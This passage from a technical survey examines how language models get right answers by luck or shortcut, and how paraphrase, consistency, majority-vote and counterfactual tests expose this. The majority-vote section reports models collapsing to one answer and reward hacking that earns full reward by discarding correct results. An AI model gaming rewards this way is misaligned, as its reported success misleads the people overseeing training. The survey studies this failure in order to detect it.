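A lenient threshold has the opposite problem. BERT-large was right under at least one wording for 65.7% of facts, more than twice the share it got right under all of them. Some of the difference is probably knowledge that only certain wordings bring out, and some is luck.

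Faghih and colleagues tried to recover such knowledge by having models write rewordings of SimpleQA questions before answering them. Six of seven models gave more correct answers. For GPT-3.5, however, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, which looks more like extra guessing than recovered knowledge. GPT-4.1's result is more convincing because correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while wrong ones barely changed.

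A rewording may also change the question by mistake, in which case a model's failure on it doesn't show whether the original correct output was lucky. In the robot policy study, one author reviewed 240 rewordings that a language model had approved and judged that 78 of them, or 32%, changed the task. Excluding these didn't materially change the results. Even if only 5% of rewordings change the meaning, a set of ten has a 40% chance of containing at least one that does.

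Jeung and colleagues used a better filter, which discarded a paraphrase if any of three models rejected it. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, the filter removed 24 of the 25 that human annotators had flagged, but also 17 that the annotators had accepted. They also found that the measured rate of contradictions largely levelled off at about seven paraphrases, so a very large set may add more bad paraphrases than information.

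### Augmentation and regularisation

Developers can also train on rewordings. They can add reworded copies of each example with the same label (augmentation), or penalise the model when its outputs for two wordings differ (regularisation).

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, compared the two on reward models. Let s be the score that a response should get, r(y) the model's score for the response, and r(y′) its score for a paraphrase. Training minimises one of these losses:

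augmentation loss = (r(y) − s)² + (r(y′) − s)²

regularisation loss = (r(y) − s)² + γ × (r(y) − r(y′))²

The researchers set γ, the weight of the penalty, to 10. Suppose the right score is 4.

| Score for original | Score for paraphrase | Augmentation loss | Regularisation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Augmentation penalises these two cases equally, while regularisation strongly favours the one where the model makes the same error twice. The penalty that regularisation adds therefore does not discourage a shortcut that affects both wordings equally.

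Wu and colleagues tested reward models by applying 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a standard set of response pairs in which one response is better. Some changes were paraphrases, and others added typos, quotation marks or irrelevant text. Leading reward models often became much less accurate, and some did worse than chance.

In the benchmark's mathematics pairs, the better response always put the answer in a box and the worse one always put it under a heading, so a model could pick the better response by format alone. Swapping the two formats lowered one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Ordinary paraphrases that kept the formats would not have revealed this shortcut.

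The next table shows accuracy before and after the changes for three versions of a reward model that the researchers trained themselves.

| Type of pair | Standard training | Augmentation | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
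| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Regularisation gave the best accuracy on changed inputs in every category except safety, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original inputs by 1.7 to 5.7 points, so the smaller drop in accuracy from original to changed inputs is partly due to the lower starting point.

The gains on paraphrases were uneven. On difficult chat, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the regularised model's by 6.4. The regularised model was already 4.2 points less accurate on the original inputs, so it was probably less accurate on the paraphrases too. When the researchers used the reward models to choose responses or train on them, a language-model judge preferred the regularised model's results over the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons.

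Jeung and colleagues used a similar penalty on the variance of a robot grader's scores across wordings. For rewordings that switched between actions and results, contradictions fell from 20.0% to 5.7% of videos, and the average error fell from 1.02 to 0.37. But the baseline was a general-purpose model that had not been trained on the scoring task. Another grader of similar size, trained on scored videos without the penalty, had contradictions on 8.6% of videos, so that training may account for much of the gain.

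The robot policy study has a better control. Rewording an instruction lowered the success rate of a policy called OpenVLA by 38 points. Li and colleagues then trained one copy further on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, and a control copy on the same demonstrations with the original instructions. Rewording still lowered the control copy's success rate by 32 points, but the copy trained on reworded instructions did 2 points better with reworded instructions than with the originals. The benefit carried over to wordings left out of training, and that copy relied on its instructions as much as before.

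That benefit may be specific to language. In *CoTinyVLA* (2026), removing reworded instructions from a small robot model's training lowered its score by 12.3 points on a test of reworded commands but did not lower its scores on six tests that changed other things. All three robot studies used labelled examples or demonstrations, not reinforcement learning.

### Reworded questions in RLVR

There is little controlled evidence on reworded questions in RLVR. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*. They wrote three rewordings of each of about 7,500 mathematics questions, sampled eight responses to each of the four wordings and calculated the advantages over all 32 responses together. They wanted more varied solutions and fewer groups in which every response gets the same reward. The share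 of test questions solved within 32 attempts rose by an average of about 5 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 4 for a 4-billion-parameter one.

These gains don't show that rewording reduced the credit given to lucky answers, because a lucky answer among the 32 attempts also counts as a success. The method rewards each correct response separately, whether or not the model is right on the other wordings. A lone lucky success gets an advantage of +5.57 among 32 pooled responses, compared with +2.65 among eight, although each response in the larger pool has a quarter of the weight in the update. A shortcut that works under all four wordings earns rewards under each of them.

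A trainer could instead reward the model only when it answers several wordings of a question correctly. That should keep many blind guesses from being rewarded, but it would also remove most of the reward on hard questions, where luck does the most damage. A model that solves a question soundly in 10% of attempts would succeed on all of three wordings only 0.1% of the time.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, tested whether RLVR on ordinary wordings produces solutions that still work when a problem is reworded. They reworded 100 competition problems three ways each and gave models 16 attempts at each rewording. They counted a problem as solved only if the model solved all three rewordings at least once.

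| Model | Training | Problems solved under all three rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 26% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitating a stronger model's solutions | 58% |
| Qwen3-4B | Released version, also trained on stronger models' feedback | 84% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Base model | 5% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Imitating worked solutions | 21% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Released version, trained with GRPO | 20% |

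The GRPO model did no better than the one trained only by imitation. However, DeepSeek started GRPO from its own imitation-trained model, not the one in the table, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. With sixteen attempts per wording, a model could also get some answers right by luck.

### Rewarding agreement alone

Some training methods reward agreement between wordings without checking whether the answer is right. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) rewards a response for resembling the responses to other wordings of the same question. It can also reward accuracy when a correct answer is available, but it doesn't for open-ended questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses a model's answers to one wording as the labels for another. It needs a capable model to write the rewordings, because a small one fails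 at this so often that much less training data is left.

Rewarding agreement reinforces a wrong answer as much as a right one if the model gives it under every wording. Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller version of BERT with a penalty for making different predictions across wordings. When they used only the penalty, agreement between wordings rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%. When they combined the penalty with ordinary training on filling in missing words, the share of facts that the model got right under every wording rose from 27.3% to 33.2%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary training alone.

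## Consistency checks across repeated attempts

A paraphrase test changes the wording of a question. Researchers can also keep the question the same and vary something about the attempt, and what they vary determines which kind of lucky correct answer they can detect.

| What varies | Luck it can expose |
|---|---|
| The whole response, sampled afresh | Guesses that differ from one sample to the next |
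| The end of the response, after a cut in the reasoning | Guesses made after the cut |
| The order of the answer options | A preference for a letter or position |
| The language of the question | Cues that work in only one language |

The simplest check is to sample new answers to the same question, which some of the labels for correctness probes already relied on. A more specific check is to cut off the reasoning partway and sample several continuations from that point. These should all reach the same answer if the reasoning so far supports it, but should vary if the model was going to guess at the end.

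### Cutting off the reasoning

In *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned this test into a training reward for models that answer questions about images. They first trained a model on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. Training on multiple-choice questions raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points, and training on open-ended ones raised it by 12.0. Rewards for lucky guesses could explain the gap, but the format also changes how hard the questions are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those rewards.

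Their method, Self-Consistency Sampling, adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. The model writes a full response, and a checker scores its answer.
2. The algorithm cuts the response, keeping for example the first 80%.
3. It adds random noise to the image and has the model finish the response, typically four times with a different amount of noise each time.
4. It counts the distinct answers, |A|, and adds a consistency reward to the usual rewards for correctness and format.

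consistency reward = c × (N − |A|)/N

Here N is the number of options and c sets the weight of the reward. The table applies the formula to a question with four options and four continuations. The first two rows use the researchers' expression for the expected number of distinct answers.

| What the model does after the cut | Average distinct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses blindly | 2.73 | 0.32c |
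| Follows a shortcut that gives the right option 95% of the time | 1.20 | 0.70c |
| Always reaches the right option | 1 | 0.75c |
| Always reaches the same wrong option | 1 | 0.75c |

The reward discourages blind guesses but barely distinguishes a good shortcut from sound reasoning. It also gives a stable error full reward, because the formula has no term for correctness. Ordinary GRPO would learn nothing from a group of eight wrong rollouts. Suppose that the continuations of one wrong rollout all agree, while the continuations of each of the other seven give two different answers. The consistent rollout then gets an advantage of +2.65, however small c is, which is as much as a lone correct rollout would get in ordinary training.

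In the published algorithm, the set of answers doesn't include the original one, so a response can earn the full consistency reward even when all its continuations contradict it.

### Does wrong reasoning scatter?

Wang and colleagues derive the method from three assumptions: each question has exactly one correct line of reasoning, every line ends in one of the options, and the correct line always leads to the correct option, while an incorrect line may lead to any option.

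They defend the first assumption by saying that most problems have a unique solution, but a problem with one answer can have several valid derivations. This matters little in practice, because any valid derivation should give stable answers. The idea that incorrect reasoning gives varied answers is weaker. The calculation behind it treats all wrong options as equally likely, but a model that misreads a diagram the same way every time will keep choosing the same wrong option.

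To check the third assumption, the researchers selected 100 correctly reasoned responses from each of six tests, removed only the final answer and had the model regenerate it four times. The model gave an average of 1.0 to 1.1 distinct answers per response. Correct reasoning therefore leads to stable answers, at least when the model has the full reasoning in front of it. The check didn't cover incorrect reasoning.

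### Large gains over a weak baseline

Wang and colleagues added the reward to four policy-gradient methods, which differ mainly in how they calculate advantages. These are the average scores of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six tests.

| Training method | Without consistency reward | With it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 57.8 | 65.5 | 7.7 |
| REINFORCE++ | 60.9 | 62.9 | 2.0 |
| REINFORCE++-baseline | 61.3 | 63.0 | 1.7 |
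| GRPO | 63.6 | 64.5 | 0.9 |

Much of RLOO's 7.7-point gain comes from its weak baseline, since RLOO without the consistency reward did worse than training the model to imitate correct answers, which scored 58.6. GRPO's gain depended on the settings. With the settings that worked best for RLOO (keeping 80% of the response and continuing it four times), GRPO scored 63.2, slightly below its score without the consistency reward. Adding the reward made RLOO training take 38% longer.

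Accuracy alone can't show whether the model reasons better, so people also read 100 correct answers per test. The share with unfaithful reasoning fell only from 25.0% before training to 21.2% afterwards. The comparison was with the model before any of this training, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the consistency reward and how much from reinforcement learning in general.

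### Shuffling the options

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called ACRE. It takes the model's reasoning and first answer, shuffles the options and asks for a second answer based on the same reasoning. ACRE then gives a bonus that depends on correctness as well as on agreement between the two answers. The table shows the bonus in ACRE's best setting, and the total if a correct first answer also earns the usual reward of 1.

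| First answer | Answer after shuffling | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

ACRE lowers the reward for a lucky first answer that fails the second time by only 0.1 out of 2. It raises the reward by much more when the reasoning led to a wrong first answer and a right second one. This may suit the problem, because on MMVU, a test of video understanding, 18.4% of an existing model's responses had correct reasoning and a wrong answer, while 2.5% had wrong reasoning and a correct answer.

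ACRE still gives a reward of 0.3 for agreeing on a wrong answer. Removing this reward lowered accuracy on MMVU from 65.6% to 64.3%, and raising it to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a small reward for agreement stabilizes training.

One diagnostic used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answer followed from the reasoning. The other measured the share of answers that stayed the same after shuffling.

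| Diagnostic | Test | Imitation only | GRPO | ACRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from reasoning | MathVista | 85.2% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Answer follows from reasoning | MMVU | 82.3% | 79.7% | 82.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | MMVU | 31.4% | 49.8% | 74.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling | VideoMME | 12.5% | 25.6% | 29.6% |
| Same answer after shuffling | TempCompass | 5.9% | 10.4% | 17.3% |

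GRPO made answers less faithful to the reasoning but more stable when the options were shuffled, so the diagnostics measure different things. The shuffling scores are very low partly because the reasoning often ends with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and C is a different option after shuffling. A sound argument can therefore fail the test, and a model can pass more often just by naming the option's content instead of its letter.

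Compared with GRPO, ACRE raised average accuracy by 2.2 points on three video tests and 1.5 points on two mathematics tests. Accuracy rose by 4.8 points on MMVU, which accounted for most of the video gain, and by 0.3 and 1.5 points on the other two video tests. The researchers had also used MMVU scores to compare bonus settings.

### Training on agreement alone

Some methods do not use known correct answers. In majority-vote training, the model answers a question several times, and each response that matches the most common answer receives a reward of 1.

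The vote can be right even when most of the responses are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and never gives any particular wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough sample will favour the right one. But if it is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, the vote will favour the mistake. In a group of eight with five identical wrong answers and three right ones, GRPO with rewards based on the vote gives each wrong response an advantage of +0.77 and each right one −1.29. With true labels, the right ones would have received +1.29 and the wrong ones −0.77.

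*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct. On each question considered separately, training could therefore only make the model more confident in the answer it already favours.

Training on many questions can improve a model even when some majority answers are wrong, because all the questions update the same weights. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, calculated the updates that majority votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. At ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined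 update still increased the expected true reward on 82% of them. Mistakes specific to one question largely cancel out when the updates are combined, and what the correct answers have in common accumulates.

Mistakes with a common cause don't cancel out. Wilson and colleagues deliberately reversed about 20% of the true rewards and estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The cosine stayed at about 1 when they reversed rewards at random, but fell to 0.29 when they systematically reversed the rewards of the longest correct responses and the shortest wrong ones. A widespread shortcut would also be a systematic error.

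Majority-vote training also corrected some mistakes on problems the model hadn't trained on. Of 134 hard mathematics problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these had a right one after 20 training steps. On the full set of 500 problems, majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true answers raised it to 84.5%.

### How agreement entrenches errors

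Chance can decide which answer a model becomes sure of. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained models by majority vote on questions with ten options. When two answers started out nearly equal, random variation in the first few groups of samples helped decide which one won. They counted a question as settled once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In runs that continued for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 settled questions later changed. These models answered with a single letter, so the result may not hold for long reasoning.

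Training can also make a model's responses agree more often without making the model better at the task. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports that, on AIME 2024 problems, agreement between a Qwen2.5-7B model's responses rose much faster under majority-vote training than under training on true answers, without a matching rise in accuracy.

In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derived the correct formula for a wheel's maximum speed. Both then gave 0 as the final answer and earned the full reward because every other response also answered 0. This is the reverse of a flawed positive, because training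 had rewarded the model for discarding a correct result.

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) explains why such a collapse can depend on the number of training questions. Training on any question affects shared habits, such as a preferred number, but only slightly changes what the model has learned about that question alone. With more questions, the model takes longer to settle on separate answers, so a small shared bias has more time to grow. In a small Transformer, removing the shared component from the output prevented the collapse, and adding it back caused one. Ding also cites work by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more.

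This is compatible with Wilson and colleagues' result, because a preference for one number is an error that occurs across many questions. Their runs were also short, and they analysed only the first 20 steps.

Taking labels from a slightly different task may help. In *Co-rewarding*, voting accuracy stayed stable when labels came from another wording of each question, but fell sharply under ordinary majority-vote training.

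### Agreement across languages

Asking the same question in another language gives a less similar second attempt to compare. In *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026) had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English mathematics questions and answer them in each language. Without using reference answers, they set the reward for each answer to the logarithm of its share of the answers across all languages. An answer with a 60% share received −0.5, and one with a 5% share received −3.0.

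Average accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems, rose by 7.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 15.1 for the 7-billion and 21.7 for the 14-billion. In a separate test of the 7-billion model, rewarding agreement within each language added only 4.6 points, while pooling all the languages added 15.4 and using the English answers as the target added 16.8.

Before training, the model already answered 78.6% of the English problems correctly, compared with an average of 44.2% across languages, and its English accuracy rose by only 3.2 points. Much of the gain therefore probably came from bringing weaker languages closer to English. Some of it may not reflect better reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model initially scored lower than the 1.5-billion-parameter one in Spanish (40.2% against 48.8%) and Russian, which suggests that something like answer formatting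 lowered its scores.

Agreement didn't help everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse in Swahili, and the smallest model got worse in English. Elhady and colleagues also kept the sampling temperature low because higher values sometimes made training unstable.

### Luck that looks like conviction

To learn more from repeated attempts, Zhang and colleagues measured which candidate answer the model gave the highest probability at each reasoning step of each response. Consistency is the share of steps at which this was the response's own final answer. Volatility measures how late in the response a different answer was still the most probable. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones.

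They then rewarded high consistency and low volatility, without using correct answers. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 68.2% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 67.8% (two fewer of the 500 problems) after majority-vote training and 67.4% after GRPO with true answers.

This reward should penalise a response that wanders and then guesses. But if the model has memorised the answer, it may favour that answer from the first step, and the response will score highly however bad the written argument is. Some of Mang and colleagues' miracle steps may be examples of this.

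Repetition is therefore most useful for catching lucky answers that vary between attempts. A memorised answer or a stable shortcut passes every time. Agreement is even less informative after training that rewards it, because the model may have learned to repeat an answer that was at first the most common only by chance.

A model that infers Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from her name can pass all four checks. It will output "Sweden" in a fresh sample, after part of its reasoning is removed, wherever "Sweden" appears among the options, and when the question is in Spanish.

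## Counterfactual inputs that change the right answer

A model that guesses birthplaces from names will be wrong about a namesake of Astrid Lindgren from Minnesota. The right answer has changed, but the cue still points to Sweden. Researchers call such a question a counterfactual input. They can also remove the cue and leave the answer alone, for example by asking where the author of *Pippi Longstocking* was born. PRISM's invented names do something different again, since they keep the cue and remove the fact. (Counterfactual credit assignment, despite its name, leaves the question as it is and adjusts the baseline.)

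A useful edit makes the right answer differ from the one the shortcut gives. Replacing Lindgren with Victor Hugo is not enough, because it changes both the right answer and the guess from the name to "France". Even the *Pippi Longstocking* question is not foolproof, because a model could first recall Lindgren's name and then guess from that.

### What one edited question adds

In the example used for paraphrase tests, a model is competent in 40% of cases, follows a shortcut to the right answer in 10%, and guesses among four options in the other 50%. Suppose the shortcut also gives the right answer to an edited question one time in five. The table shows how many cases of each kind pass each test if guesses are independent.

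| The model must be right on | Competent | Shortcut | Guesses | Unsound share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | 40% | 10% | 12.5% | 36% |
| The original and two paraphrases | 40% | 10% | 0.8% | 21% |
| The original and one edited question | 40% | 2% | 3.1% | 11% |
| The original, two paraphrases and one edited question | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |
| The original and three edited questions, if the shortcut survives each one independently | 40% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
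| The original and three edited questions, if the same shortcuts survive every time | 40% | 2% | 0.2% | 5% |

One edited question is more effective here than two paraphrases because it removes most of the shortcut cases. Unlike paraphrases, it also catches a model that repeats its first guess, because the edit changes the right answer. But somebody has to work out the new answer.

### Running programs on altered tables

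Researchers in semantic parsing could test this idea thoroughly because they can run a program on as many inputs as they like. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied questions about Wikipedia tables. One question was where an athlete listed in a table of results had last finished first, and the answer was Thailand. Two spurious programs also returned Thailand. One picked the first-place finish with the longest time, and the other subtracted one from the year in the last row and looked up the venue for that year.

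On average, about 25,000 programs gave the right answer to a question, although many were different ways of writing the same calculation. Pasupat and Liang narrowed them down in four steps:

1. They made 30 altered tables for each question by redrawing the cells within each column.
2. They ran every candidate program on these tables and grouped the programs that always agreed, which left an average of 1,237 groups.
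3. They chose the five tables whose answers would best separate the groups.
4. They obtained the right answers for those five tables and discarded every program that disagreed.

On one altered table, the right answer to the question about first places became China, but the program that picked the entry with the longest time returned Germany.

When the answers came from correct programs that the researchers had written by hand, the five tables eliminated 98.3% of the spurious programs. Crowd workers' answers were less reliable, eliminating every candidate for 11.3% of questions and the correct programs for 9%. This was partly because some altered tables made no sense, such as those that listed people as dying before they were born. On the remaining questions, the crowd workers' answers eliminated 92.1% of the spurious programs. Allowing each program one disagreement reduced the cases with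 no surviving candidate to 3%, but then only 78% of the spurious programs were eliminated.

The altered tables could not distinguish between all the programs. Sorted columns stayed sorted, so a program that looked for the latest year always gave the same answer as one that looked for the bottom row.

A program follows the same procedure on every table, but a language model may recall the answer to a familiar question and work out the answer to an edited one. Success on the edited question is therefore weaker evidence about how the model answered the original.

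### Sentences that defeat a shortcut

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) started with a guess about which shortcuts models had learned for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In MNLI, a standard training set, when the second sentence uses only words from the first, the first usually implies it (2,158 examples, against 261 where it does not). McCoy and colleagues therefore built a test called HANS around three suspected shortcuts.

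| Shortcut: the first sentence implies | Example where it fails |
|---|---|
| Any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
| Any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

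HANS has 30,000 examples, and the shortcut fails on half of them. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, which scored 84% on MNLI. All four were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut failed, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on sentences that swapped the subject and the object.

Difficulty does not explain this pattern. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MNLI, but they scored 75% on the examples where the shortcut works and 77% on those where it fails. If the sentences were just too hard for the model, its accuracy should have dropped on both kinds of example.

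HANS can expose only the shortcuts its designers thought of. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) relied less on guessing shortcuts. Experts took examples from ten existing tests and made small edits that usually changed the right answer, without checking which edits fooled a model. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model is consistent on the set only if it gets all of them right.

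| Test | Original score | Score on edited examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (positive or negative) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8% |
| Statements about pairs of images | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1% |
| Questions requiring arithmetic on a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0% |
| Grammar (what a phrase attaches to) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3% |

On the grammar test, the choice was usually between two words, so a parser that always picked the same word would be right on one version and wrong on the other. A consistency of 17.3% suggests that the parser mostly picked the same word for both versions.

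Gardner and colleagues also tested themselves on four of the ten tests. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited examples. Their scores fell most on questions about what a word in a text refers to. The model lost 15.1 points on that test, and some of that loss probably came from the edited questions being harder. They warn that contrast sets can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that the model has it, because no set covers every nearby input.

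### Mathematics problems with new numbers or a new method

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wrote two variants, one simple and one hard, of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. The simple edits mostly changed numbers and left the original method of solution intact. The hard edits changed the wording about as little, but the original method no longer worked. Both kinds changed the answer, so a model could not pass by reciting the old one.

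| Model | Original | Same method works | New method needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

These models are well behind today's leading systems. Even so, the two best lost almost no accuracy on altered problems that the same method could still solve, so few of their correct answers to the original problems can have come from memorising the final number.

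MetaMath-13B is a clearer case of memorised answers. On problems from the training portion of MATH, simple edits cut its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3%. On problems from the test portion, its accuracy rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%. If the edits had only made the problems harder, accuracy should have fallen on both groups. Most of the model's correct answers on the training problems were therefore probably lucky in the sense used here.

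The losses on hard edits are more difficult to interpret. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three give presentations. The chance that the three sit next to each other is 1/12. The edited version asks for the chance that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors by each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to this kind of misapplied memory. The other errors included algebra mistakes and missed cases.

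A model that applies a familiar method to an edited problem where it no longer works may still have solved the original properly. The hard edits also require more advanced mathematics by design, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) notes that they make the problems more complex. Failing a harder problem doesn't show that the original answer was lucky, just as failing to solve a quintic equation doesn't show that a pupil solved a quadratic by luck.

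### What a failure on the edited question means

Suppose a competent model in the earlier example passes the edited question only 80% of the time, because the question is harder or its answer key is wrong. The shortcut and the guesses still pass as often as before.

| Right on the original, then | Competent | Shortcut | Guesses | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the edited question | 32% | 2% | 3.1% | 14% |
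| Wrong on the edited question | 8% | 8% | 9.4% | 69% |

The cases that pass are still mostly sound, so a researcher could use them as examples of competence. But nearly a third of the cases that fail are sound too, so a trainer who treated every failure as a lucky answer and withheld credit would penalise a good deal of valid reasoning.

Reviewing the edits can catch wrong answer keys, but it doesn't show whether an edit changed a problem's difficulty. To check that, a researcher needs a comparison group, such as problems the model has never seen or people who attempt both the original and edited versions.

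### Predicting which answers survive

Testing a model on edited problems takes many attempts per problem, so it would be useful to predict from its hidden states whether a model that answers the original correctly would also answer the edited versions correctly. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, set up a competition to make this prediction for olympiad-level mathematics. Mathematicians turned each problem into a template with a short program that computes the answer, so the organisers can generate new versions.

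The organisers list seven kinds of edit. Five change the surface: rewording, new names, a new setting, irrelevant information and typos. Another uses expert knowledge of the problem to mislead a model without changing the answer. Only the last kind changes the right answer, by making the problem unsolvable.

Editing individual problems sharply lowered some recent models' accuracy. Rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. Making a third unsolvable lowered Qwen3.5's from 100% to 10%. The organisers chose these examples to show that such edits can cause failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how often they do.

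A probe on the last token of the problem predicted survival with 58.4% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 50% by chance. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, an entry in the competition, reports that the probe's accuracy averaged 50.1% over all layers and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen without looking at the test cases. A classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.2%.

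That entry used a different kind of probe, trained without survival labels to predict how long a Qwen model's reasoning would be on 497 olympiad problems. The researchers then predicted that correct answers to problems with short expected reasoning would survive.

| Method | Correct on 34 labelled cases | Correct on 14 hidden cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict every time for each model | 18 | 9 |
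| Length of the problem's text | 24 | – |
| Probe for expected reasoning length | 28 | 10 |

The researchers chose short reasoning as a predictor of survival only after looking at the labelled cases, which makes the figure of 28 look better than it should. The probe's AUROC was 0.88 on the labelled olympiad cases but 0.35 on problems from MATH, so the relation reversed on MATH and answers to easier problems survived less often.

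The reversal probably reflects what the labels measure. A correct answer counted as fragile if any one kind of edit lowered accuracy by at least 25 points. On MATH, the edit that did so was usually a new setting. On the olympiad problems, it was most often the added contradiction, although that estimate rests on seven problems. In a separate test with contradictory versions of competition problems, the model Skywork never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them.

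Someone who solves a problem correctly may still overlook a contradiction added to it. The labels therefore seem to measure whether a model checks the premises rather than whether its first answer was lucky. The labels also agreed whenever two models had them for the same problem, but luck should vary more between models, since one may have memorised an answer that another has to work out.

Some evidence links missed contradictions to memorization. A Qwen model detected added contradictions in 23% of attempts on the fifth of problems that seemed most familiar to it, and in 39% of attempts on the least familiar fifth. Problem length explained part of the difference, and after controlling for length, the remaining link was not statistically significant.

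### Training on edited pairs

If a shortcut works in nearly all the training examples, adding examples where it fails should make a model less likely to learn it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to create such examples from film reviews. The workers edited positive reviews to make them negative and negative reviews to make them positive, changing only what they had to.

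In the original reviews, the word "horror" tended to go with a negative verdict and "romantic" with a positive one. Workers left such words unchanged when they edited a review to reverse its verdict. Any pair that contained "horror" therefore had it once with each verdict, and the word stopped being a useful cue. The table shows accuracy for a small network trained from scratch and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Small network, original reviews | Small network, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
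|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

In the second row, the small network trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals, which shows that edited reviews have cues of their own. Kaushik and colleagues also tested five kinds of model on new material: Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, models trained on a mix of original and edited reviews did better than models trained on the same number of reviews, all original.

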